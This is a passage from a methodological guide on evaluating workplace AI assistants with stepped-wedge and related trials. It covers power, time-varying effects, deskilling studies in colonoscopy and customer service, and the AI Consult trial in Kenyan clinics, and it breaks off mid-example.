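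The standard error for burnout was about 0.137 standard deviations, very close to the planned 0.134. I calculated this by dividing the standard error of about 0.094 points, implied by the interval for burnout, by the standard deviation of about 0.69 points, implied by the three waves' baseline figures. The slides print the standard deviation as 0.96, apparently with the digits transposed. The standard error for fulfilment was smaller, at about 0.09. The burnout effect was about 0.64 standard deviations, larger than the 0.44 in the plan. The effect in points was also 0.44, but this match is a coincidence.

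Wave sizes also affect power. Hemming (2016), in *Sample size calculations for stepped wedge trials using design effects*, works through a trial with eight clusters and five switching dates. Power is 77% if the three extra clusters go into the first three waves and 83% if they go into the first two and the last. Wisconsin's waves had 22, 21 and 23 people instead of the planned 22 each, which makes almost no difference.

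### A hospital-wide trial at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, ran a stepped-wedge trial of predictive software, randomising whole hospital units. A hospital could introduce an AI assistant in the same way.

*Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care* (Strechen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system intended to provide more in-person interpreters for patients who prefer a language other than English. Each weekday morning, software ranked these patients by the complexity of their care, and a member of staff checked the list. The language service then sent each patient's nurse a message recommending an interpreter and explaining how to book one. In units that did not yet have the system, clinicians had to remember to consider an interpreter themselves. Seven of the 35 units were due to switch to the system every 60 days, in random order.

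The trial ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and included 749 admissions without the system and 672 with it. Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* that patients did not get an interpreter sooner with the system. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups first saw one, was 1.02 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.29). The abstract gives no figures for the main outcome, whether patients saw an in-person interpreter at all, except that the odds ratio was close to or above 1. Barwise and colleagues regard the findings as support for a larger trial, but the findings are equally compatible with a message that had no effect.

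Strechen and colleagues based the trial's power calculation on 12 clusters with 500 to 700 eligible patients each, or at least 6,000 in total, but the trial enrolled only 1,421, an average of 41 per unit. An organisation can avoid such a shortfall by counting the cases in last year's records that meet the trial's exact eligibility criteria.

The units also shared a limited number of interpreters, and as more units switched, more nurses received messages recommending them. If an interpreter went to a patient in a switched unit instead of a patient in a waiting unit, the trial would record a gain in the switched unit and a loss in the waiting one, although the hospital as a whole had gained nothing. The benefit per unit could also shrink with each wave as demand approached the number of interpreters available. The Hussey and Hughes model assumes that neither happens. An assistant that sends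 work to a shared team, such as a pharmacy or a legal department, would cause the same problems.

### Arguments for and against the design

*The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006), an early review, gives two reasons to choose a stepped wedge: people expect the intervention to do more good than harm, so it would be unethical to leave some participants without it, or the organisation cannot deliver it to everyone at once.

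Critics object to the first reason. If researchers already know that an intervention works, they don't need a trial and can't justify making people wait. If they don't know, they have no basis for promising it to everyone. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts much of this, and says that when the main purpose is to measure an effect, delaying the intervention is justified only if its benefit is in real doubt. But it defends the design when an organisation is introducing something for its benefits and has to do so in phases. Some people will then wait regardless of the research, and randomising the order provides better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

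The defence applies to many AI assistant rollouts. Wisconsin had bought its licences for clinical use and could not train everyone at once. Drawing lots delayed nobody who would otherwise have started on time, and it is at least as fair as letting senior staff go first. The defence fails if an organisation could give everyone access at once, as Vanderbilt did, and staggers the dates only for the sake of the study. The study then needs the same genuine doubt about the benefit as any other trial.

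A stepped wedge commits the organisation to giving everyone a tool that may turn out to be harmful. The evaluator should therefore set a checkpoint before each wave, with a written rule for when to postpone that wave. For example, a rise in serious errors in the first wave would be a reason to postpone the second.

The statistical objection is harder to answer. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that, other things being equal, a stepped wedge has a greater risk of bias than a parallel cluster trial. A parallel trial observes both groups over the same months, so a general trend cancels out whatever its shape, whereas the effect estimated from a stepped wedge depends partly on whether the analyst has modelled the trend correctly. The risk of bias is greatest when there are only a few clusters and they are very different from one another. For this reason, the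 extension of the CONSORT reporting checklist to stepped-wedge trials requires researchers to justify their choice of design.

Supporters of the stepped wedge say it needs fewer clusters because each cluster is compared with itself. Kasza, Bowden and colleagues (2022) call this a crucial advantage in *The batched stepped wedge design*. The advantage holds when clusters differ a lot from one another. Baio and colleagues found that a stepped wedge needed fewer clusters than a parallel trial with a similar number of measurements when the intraclass correlation was above about 0.1, but the two designs were more alike at low correlations. Many outcomes measured on patients in different clinics have low intraclass correlations.

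Analysts can also avoid relying on the trend by comparing waves only within the same period, then averaging the results. This keeps the protection of randomisation but discards the before-and-after information. In Wisconsin, only weeks 1–6 and 7–12 had people in both conditions. The average of those two comparisons, without using anyone's earlier scores, would have had a standard error of about 0.21 and a power of only 43%. This estimate is still worth reporting as a check. If the full model finds a large benefit and the within-period estimate has the opposite sign, there is reason to doubt how the full model handles time.

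An organisation that can train half its staff at once should usually prefer a parallel trial in which the second half gets the assistant at the end. At Wisconsin, this design would have reduced power by six percentage points but kept a comparison group for the full 24 weeks. Wisconsin would also have had to train 33 people in the first week instead of 22, and the other 33 would have waited six months for the assistant, whereas nobody waited more than three months in the stepped wedge. A health system with few trainers and clinicians eager to start had good reasons to choose the stepped wedge, as Wisconsin did.

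The stepped wedge suits a rollout that will happen anyway, when training or licences limit how fast it can go and the outcome responds within a few weeks. It is a poor choice in three situations:

- The assistant might do serious harm, or its benefit is in real doubt. A tool that recommends treatments and has never been tried on patients needs a comparison group that lasts, and an organisation that has not promised it to everyone.
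- The outcome is slow. Staff turnover will hardly change in six weeks, so the first wave's results would appear after the comparison group had gone. Longer periods would help, but three periods of six months make an 18-month trial of software that changes every few weeks.
- The dates are unreliable. If half the sites are still waiting for a security review or an agreement with a union, the random order will not survive.

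### What goes wrong during a rollout

Stepped-wedge trials depend on their rollout schedule, so ordinary project delays can weaken the evidence. The evaluator should watch for signs of delay from the first week.

| Problem | Early sign | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A site starts late | Unsigned approvals or untrained staff two weeks before the date | Periods marked 1 include people without the assistant, so the effect looks smaller |
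| People start early | Logins before the official date, or a rise in pasted text | Periods marked 0 include users, so the effect looks smaller |
| People drop out before their turn | More withdrawals or missing surveys in the later waves | The comparison group no longer resembles the group it started as |
| Something else changes | A new note template, staffing rule or version of the assistant | Harmless if it affects every wave equally, misleading if it does not |

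When a wave starts late, the main analysis should normally use the scheduled start date. Sites that miss their dates are often disorganised, so moving their data into the comparison group would undo the randomisation. A second analysis can use the actual dates to show how much the delay affected the results.

Some delays are predictable. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that ideally all sites would be in place at the start and not know when they will switch to the intervention, but in practice researchers may recruit some sites later, and sites want time to prepare. Kasza and colleagues propose running the trial in batches. The sites that are ready form one small stepped wedge, and the others form another once they have approval. If the analysis estimates separate period effects for each batch, a delay between batches does not reduce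 power. A company could start six prepared offices in March and the other six once their works councils agree. It should not rely on the first batch alone, since Kasza and colleagues encourage using more than nine clusters in any stepped-wedge trial.

In trials of AI assistants, the most likely problem is that people start using one before their turn, because they can open a similar assistant on their phones. If a fifth of those waiting did this and benefited as much as the official users, the power of a trial like Wisconsin's would drop from 85% to about 65%. A shorter wait reduces the temptation.

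Losing people from the last wave reduces power less than one might expect. If six of Wisconsin's 22 third-wave clinicians had left before the start, power would have been about 81%. The greater risk is bias, because the most exhausted people may leave first. The remaining comparison group would then look healthier, which would hide part of the benefit. The evaluator should keep surveying people who decide not to use the assistant, and should not replace them with volunteers from outside the draw.

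Other changes in the organisation can bias the estimate of the assistant's effect unless they reach everyone in the same way. The period effects adjust for a flu season that makes all clinics busier, but not for a new note template that goes only to clinicians with the assistant, because each wave gets the template at the same time as the assistant. Managers should postpone such changes until the last wave has settled in, or make them for all waves on the same day. They cannot postpone an update by the vendor, which is why Wisconsin combined its trial with drift monitoring.

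## Measuring effects that grow, fade or leave people less skilled

The Hussey and Hughes model assumes an immediate and constant effect. But an assistant's effect may change with exposure time, the time since a person or site started using the assistant.

Some of these changes are welcome, such as the benefit growing as people learn which tasks the assistant does well and how to describe a problem to it. Others are harmful. Staff who see many unhelpful warnings may start dismissing all of them, including the correct ones (alert fatigue). Staff who see many good drafts may stop checking them and miss the bad ones (over-reliance). People who leave a task to the assistant for months may also get worse at doing it themselves.

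An evaluator who tracks only time can easily mistake over-reliance for learning. Doctors spend less time on notes each month as they get better at using the assistant, but they also spend less time if they stop reading drafts before signing them. Any audit of signed notes should therefore compare error rates by how long each doctor has used the assistant. Loss of skill doesn't show while the assistant is running, so detecting it requires measuring people's work without the assistant.

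### How the standard estimate can get the sign wrong

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the Hussey and Hughes model estimates when the effect changes with exposure time. The answer is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights always add up to 1, but they are unequal and some can be negative. They depend on the number of waves, Q, and on a quantity called φ:

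φ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

Here τ² is the variance between clusters, σ² is the variance within them and n is the number of people measured in each cluster in each period. φ is the share of the variation in cluster averages that comes from lasting differences between clusters. It can be large even if the intraclass correlation is small. With a correlation of 0.05, φ is 0.34 for 10 people per cluster and 0.72 for 50.

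The weight on the effect at exposure time s, counted in periods, is

6(s − Q − 1)[(1 + 2φQ)s − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] ÷ [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

For four waves and φ = 0.5, the weight on the first period of exposure is 6 × (−4) × (5 − 14) ÷ 240 = 0.9. The table shows all four weights and the result of applying them to a hypothetical assistant that has no effect for two periods and then helps.

| Period of exposure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
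|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 1 |
| True effect (invented) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Average 1.5 |
| Weight × effect | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The true effect is never below zero and averages 1.5, yet the standard estimate is −0.7. A manager would withdraw a useful assistant.

The layout of the trial explains the reversal. Suppose the effects are extra cases resolved per day, and nothing else changes during the trial:

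| Extra cases per day | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (starts in period 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wave 2 (starts in period 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wave 3 (starts in period 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave 4 (starts in period 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In period 5, waves 1 and 2 both improve by 2 cases a day. The model assumes that they already had the assistant's full effect, so it attributes much of this improvement to a general trend. That trend should also have lifted wave 4, which has just received the assistant. Because wave 4 has not improved, the model estimates that the assistant harmed it.

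A fading effect causes the opposite error. If the true effects were 4, 2, 0 and 0, the average would again be 1.5, but the standard estimate would be 4.2, higher than the effect at any point in the trial. An assistant that people use enthusiastically for a month and then abandon could look like a great success.

Trials with few waves have the same problem. With three waves, four surveys and the φ of 0.65 planned for the Wisconsin trial, the weights are 1.12, 0.13 and −0.25. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the first six weeks of use, which makes it important that the Wisconsin team found no variation in the effect over time.

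Kenny and colleagues also reanalysed two real trials. One removed weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards in random order. The standard model estimated that patients stayed about 12% longer without the services, while a model that allowed for exposure time estimated an average increase of about 26%. The other trial, in Washington State, tested whether treating the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections, without examining them first, reduced infections. The odds ratio was 0.95 under the standard model, suggesting a small benefit, and 1.17 under the model that allowed for exposure time, suggesting harm. Both intervals included 1, meaning no effect, so this trial shows only that the choice of model can change the direction of an estimate.

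### Estimating the whole curve

The evaluator can fix this by replacing the single effect in the model with a separate effect for each exposure time. The estimates then show how the effect changes with exposure, and the evaluator can take their plain average. In the invented example, the expected estimates are 0, 0, 2 and 4, and their average is the correct 1.5. The protocol should state whether the main result will be this average or the effect at the longest exposure time. The average describes the rollout period, while the effect at the longest exposure time is a better guide to next year if the effect has levelled off.

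Estimating the effect by period of exposure reduces precision. For four waves and φ = 0.5, the standard error of the average is 1.44 times that of the standard estimate, so the trial needs about twice as many clusters for an equally precise result. Because only wave 1 reaches the fourth period of exposure, the standard error for that period is 2.4 times that of the standard estimate, which would take about six times as many clusters to offset. Levy and Yamal (2026), in *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects*, likewise find that a trial of several interventions can need several times as many clusters when the effects build up gradually. An evaluator who expects slow learning should allow for it when setting the sample size, before recruitment.

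There are cheaper compromises:

- The model can assume that the curve levels off after a certain exposure time and pool everything after that point. In the Australian data, assuming that this happened by the third period halved the width of the interval for the long-term effect. If the curve was still rising, however, the estimate is biased.
- The researchers can keep measuring after the last wave has started. In Kenny and colleagues' simulations, one or two extra rounds made the long-term estimate much more precise but did little for the average.
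- The model can treat the effects at different exposure times as random variations around a common mean, so that well-measured periods support poorly measured ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions*, extend this approach to trials of more than one tool.

Kenny and colleagues advise against using the standard model for a trial's main result unless there is good reason to expect an immediate effect. Even then, they recommend checking the result with a flexible model. This advice is sound for trials of AI assistants because people nearly always have to learn to use them.

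A parallel trial avoids the difficulty. Everyone in the assistant group starts at the same time, so comparing the two groups month by month shows how the effect changes. This is another reason to prefer a parallel trial when the organisation can train half its staff at once.

### When the model changes during the trial

Learning depends on how long each person has had the assistant, but a vendor's update reaches everyone on the same date, so the assistant's effect can also vary with calendar time. If an update in June improves the assistant, the effect rises in June for people who started in January as well as those who started in May.

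*Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) examines what happens when analysts confuse exposure time and calendar time. The standard estimate is fairly accurate when the effect changes over calendar time, because none of its weights on the calendar periods is negative. With four waves, the weights on periods 2, 3 and 4 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Period 5 gets no weight because no comparison group is left. If an update raises the effect from 1 to 3 at the start of period 4, the true average over periods 2 to 4 is 1.67 and the standard estimate is 1.6.

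A model with a separate effect for each exposure time can get the sign of the average effect wrong when the true effect varies with calendar time instead. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, with nine waves, the true effect fell from 6 to 0 over calendar time and averaged 1.3, but this model estimated a negative average. Fitting calendar-time effects when the true effect grew with exposure also reversed the sign.

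Analysts can't rely on the data to show which model is right. Lee and colleagues reanalysed data from the Australian wards and found that the calendar-time average was close to the standard estimate, while the exposure-time average was much higher. They could not tell which curve was correct, so the 26% increase is correct only if the effect depended on exposure time. They recommend using prior knowledge to decide how the effect is likely to vary.

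With an AI assistant, evaluators often have reason to expect both kinds of change, since staff learn while the vendor updates the model. Lee and colleagues left that case for future work. Freezing the version removes the most obvious source of calendar-time change and makes the exposure curve easier to interpret. If the organisation can't freeze it, the evaluator should plot each wave's results separately and mark the dates of updates. A jump in every wave on the same date suggests an update, whereas a rise two months after each wave's start suggests learning. If the two flexible models give estimates with opposite signs, the trial has not settled the direction of the effect.

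### The stepped double wedge

None of these models can detect a loss of skill, because people in an ordinary stepped-wedge trial keep the assistant once they get it. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi proposed a "stepped double wedge", which assigns people at random to start with the tool and lose it at staggered dates, gain it at staggered dates, always have it or never have it. The table shows a four-month version, where 1 marks a month with the tool, and invented results for the four groups that matter in month 4.

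| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Correct decisions in month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 82% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Start in month 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Start in month 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Start in month 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 78% |
| Stop in month 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Stop in month 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Stop in month 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 66% |

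Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares two groups in the same month:

- The global effect compares always having the tool with never having it: 82 − 70 = +12 percentage points.
- The immediate effect compares getting it for the first time with never having it: 78 − 70 = +8.
- The habituation effect compares always having it with getting it for the first time: 82 − 78 = +4.
- The skilling effect compares having just lost it with never having had it: 66 − 70 = −4.

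The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, the tool helps immediately, helps more with practice and leaves people worse at working without it. An ordinary parallel trial would measure only the 12 points.

A global effect close to zero can result from either of two problems that need different solutions. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect positive, people make mistakes while they learn, so they should practise on old cases first or get a simpler interface. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative, people may have come to trust the tool too much or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Logs can help too, because people who trust a tool too much accept its wrong advice, while people who ignore it also reject its correct advice.

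The design is also relevant to trials that switch an assistant on for a random half of each person's tasks. Participants get only half the normal exposure, so they form weaker habits than they would in full use. If a tool is right 90% of the time and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, then by Wang and Baiocchi's formula a long trial of this kind would understate the tool's benefit by 8 percentage points.

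Getting this extra information requires many participants. With eight groups of equal size, only the "always" and "never" groups, a quarter of the participants, contribute to the estimate of the global effect in month 4. The group sizes that Wang and Baiocchi recommend raise that share to about a third, whereas in a parallel trial everyone contributes. In their simulations of growing reliance on a tool, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising single decisions only with more than about 175 people when the habit was strong, or about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. Few of the reviewed trials dealt with changing behaviour, although all included people who used a tool repeatedly.

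The method also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, recommends a single decision and does not adapt to its user. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models violate all three assumptions. After an update, a randomised comparison between two groups in the same month is still fair, but it measures something different. People who have had the assistant all along learned their habits from the old version, so the habituation effect would reflect both their experience and how well that experience suits the new version.

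The skilling effect needs careful interpretation even when the tool does not change. Someone who loses an assistant overnight may do worse because their templates have gone or because they are annoyed, and may recover within a week. Measuring the same people again after a month without the assistant would help separate disruption from lost skill. Few employers will agree to remove a popular assistant for that long, but many could switch it off for randomly chosen teams for a few days, if staff can do the work safely without it.

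### Customer-service agents during outages

Unplanned outages can provide similar evidence. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

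The effects varied widely with agents' experience and skill. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, resolving around 30% more issues per hour. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

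The gain appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then lasted for as long as the study followed the agents. During system outages, agents who had been using the suggestions still handled chats faster than they had before they got them, and the improvement tended to be larger after longer exposure. This is evidence that the agents had not simply come to depend on the suggestions, and it suggests a positive skilling effect, in Wang and Baiocchi's terms. The suggestions may have taught new agents what experienced colleagues say.

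However, the company did not randomise the order in which agents got the assistant. Comparing agents with colleagues who were still waiting, and with their own earlier work, removes general trends and lasting differences between people, but not bias from the order in which teams got the assistant. If managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway, perhaps because they had a new supervisor, some of the 15% is due to the supervisor. Struggling agents may also have left, so those who remained after several months may have been the ones learning fastest.

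The evidence from outages is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Outages were rare, and customers who arrive during one may have different problems. New agents also improve quickly without any assistant, so the estimated learning effect depends on how well the analysis separates ordinary experience from exposure to AI. The company could have settled this by switching the assistant off for randomly chosen agents on randomly chosen days.

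*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later, large trial that did randomise access, on Alibaba's shopping platform. The assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions, which helped agents respond faster. Customer ratings rose most for the fifth of agents with the lowest prior ratings and fell for the fifth with the highest. Two studies in different companies have therefore found that the weakest agents gain most and that the best may do slightly worse. The Alibaba study did not examine long-run learning or loss of skill. An employer should monitor its best agents' work closely, since any decline could also reduce the quality of the examples from which later assistants learn.

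### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from studies of software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. This software is not an assistant either, but it allows a clear test of how well doctors perform without it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

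Budzyń and co-workers (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio after adjustment for other factors was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

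A fall of a fifth in three months would be serious, because missed adenomas can turn into cancers. But the study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes over those six months, such as the season, the mix of patients or the workload, could have contributed. The interval for the 6.0-point fall also matches one calculated for 1,443 independent examinations. Only 19 doctors did these examinations, so the true uncertainty is greater if some doctors' detection rates changed more than others'.

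In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
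|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced group's detection rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise came from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start each did no more than 25 examinations after the removal. The odds ratio of 1.03 is adjusted for this change.

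These results contradict the Polish ones less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish estimate. The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were using the software for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once the software has gone. Their outcome also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are easier to miss.

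The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors' examinations in the last phase were on average about 17 months later than those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. These doctors' patients were also somewhat older in the last phase. Polyps are more likely in older patients, and the odds ratios in the table do not adjust for this.

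Pedersen and colleagues discuss a Japanese study in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of using such software, and the doctors with the highest rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But doctors could improve for many other reasons over three years, so the result can't show how the software affected their skill.

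On this evidence, a hospital should treat loss of skill as a real possibility of unknown size. A randomised trial could measure it by giving the software to half the doctors and comparing both groups' unaided examinations some months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 examinations per group if they were all independent. With 40 examinations per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, it would need about 1,460 per group, or 37 doctors in each. Few hospitals have that many doctors, so several would have to run the trial together.

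## Choosing outcomes and interpreting a result of no benefit

Colonoscopies are meant to prevent cancer, but the colonoscopy studies counted the growths doctors found, because cancers take years to appear and most patients never get one. An evaluator of an AI assistant faces a similar choice. Changes in what staff do show up quickly but may not matter to patients or customers. The results that matter to them are often rare, and they depend on many things besides the assistant.

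### From advice to outcome

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how AI Consult, Penda Health's assistant, helped a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who treated him, is a clinical officer, which means she has a three-year diploma and sees patients without a doctor. She thought he had a cold. Then AI Consult displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

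The boy benefited because someone had recorded his heart rate, the advice was right, Njeri acted on it and a specialist could treat him. If any of these steps had failed, the assistant would have made no difference. A process measure records an intermediate step, such as whether the clinician ordered the right test, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient.

Effects shrink along this chain. Suppose that clinicians make treatment errors in 300 of every 1,000 visits and that 5% of these errors cause the treatment to fail. Another five treatments fail for unrelated reasons, which makes 20 failures. An assistant detects 80% of the errors and clinicians act on half of its warnings, which prevents 120 errors. The error rate falls from 30% to 18%, but failures fall only from 20 to 14 per 1,000. Ignoring clustering, a trial would need about 195 visits per group for an 80% chance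 of detecting the change in errors, and about 7,300 for the same chance of detecting the change in failures.

*Evaluating policy and service interventions* (Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) makes the same comparison for health services in general. In its example, a study of outcomes has to be about four times as large as a study of errors, even if every bad outcome results from an error. If errors cause only a quarter of the bad outcomes, the study of outcomes has to be more than 200 times as large.

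Lilford and colleagues also describe a hospital computer system that costs £200 per admission. It would be worth buying if it gave two people per 1,000 admissions five more years of healthy life. If 10% of patients normally die, detecting that benefit would take a study of 700,000 patients. A cheap tool can be worth having even when no feasible study could detect its effect on patients. In such cases, they recommend measuring an earlier step, provided there is good evidence that it affects the outcome. That condition is easy to overlook. *Implementation science*, a statement by the editors of the journal of that name, points out that a rise in antidepressant prescribing does not necessarily mean better care and may mean worse.

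### When reviewers of notes and treating doctors disagree

In many studies of medical AI assistants, experts rate written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such ratings can be trusted. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with less training than a doctor examined patients and wrote care plans. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without a label showing which was which.

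The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians on site found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower (95% interval from 4.0 lower to 2.2 higher).

Academic doctors who had not met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them. In their ratings, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, compared with only 4 points lower in the ratings of the physicians who had treated the same 59 patients. The model led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not help them catch more cases of any of the three.

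The disagreement between the two groups of doctors is less certain than the other results. Abaluck and colleagues picked the 59 patients because the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the versions. With so few patients, chance could explain part of the disagreement. The academics may also have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to the long-term risks of high blood pressure. But someone who reads only the notes cannot see what the writer failed to notice. Evaluators who rely on such ratings should have a second clinician examine at least a sample of the patients.

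### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients after they left the clinic. The trial ran in 16 Penda Health clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025, starting four days after Korom and colleagues finished their study in the same network. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The assistant was almost identical to the one Korom and colleagues studied. The paper lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is a mistake.

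The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the AI assistant. Two family physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event independently, and a third settled disagreements they could not resolve.

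The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347.

| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Rating | Rating | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | Rating | Rating | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
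| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Rating | Rating | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

The trial found no clear effect on treatment failure (p = 0.13). The physicians' ratings of 2,000 records clearly favour AI Consult. However, officers could copy the software's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may have partly rated the assistant's own writing. The specific decisions in the last two rows did not improve, although the antibiotic comparison is too small to rule out a useful gain. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in each.

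Running the model cost US$0.04 per patient, excluding software, training and support. Antibiotic spending was US$0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult (interval 0.04 to 0.25), but the team chose that comparison after the trial.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%), neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified. Officers had followed at least some of the advice in at least two-thirds of these 716 cases, since they ignored it completely in only 232 of the 1,000.

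Agweyu and colleagues recorded 921 departures from the protocol. Officers who had not consented to take part saw 570 patients, officers from both groups saw another 306, and a configuration error gave officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult in the remaining 45 cases. The analysis was not strictly intention to treat, because it left out the 876 patients in the first two categories, as well as 254 whom several officers from the same group had treated.

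Excluding patients who saw more than one officer could have removed some of the events the trial was meant to count. The team says that patients saw more than one officer partly because of shift changes and follow-up reviews, and a patient who comes back for a review may be one whose treatment has failed. Analysing every patient according to the first officer they saw would show whether the exclusions changed the result.

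### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The AI Consult group had eight more treatment failures than the comparison group, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours AI Consult. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", and a reader would not guess from this that the raw count was higher in the AI Consult group. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so the explanation below is an inference from their table of patients by clinic.

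The two groups of patients mostly came from different clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI Consult group and only 24 to the comparison group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI Consult officers happened to work, the raw rates will make the assistant look worse than it is. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

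The following example uses real patient numbers from two clinics but invented failure rates. It assumes that without AI Consult, 1% of treatments fail at Pipeline and 3% at Zimmerman, and that AI Consult prevents 23% of the failures at each clinic.

| Expected failures (invented rates) | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 5.9 of 585 (1.0%) | 0.7 of 90 (0.8%) |
| Zimmerman | 12.0 of 401 (3.0%) | 25.1 of 1,088 (2.3%) |
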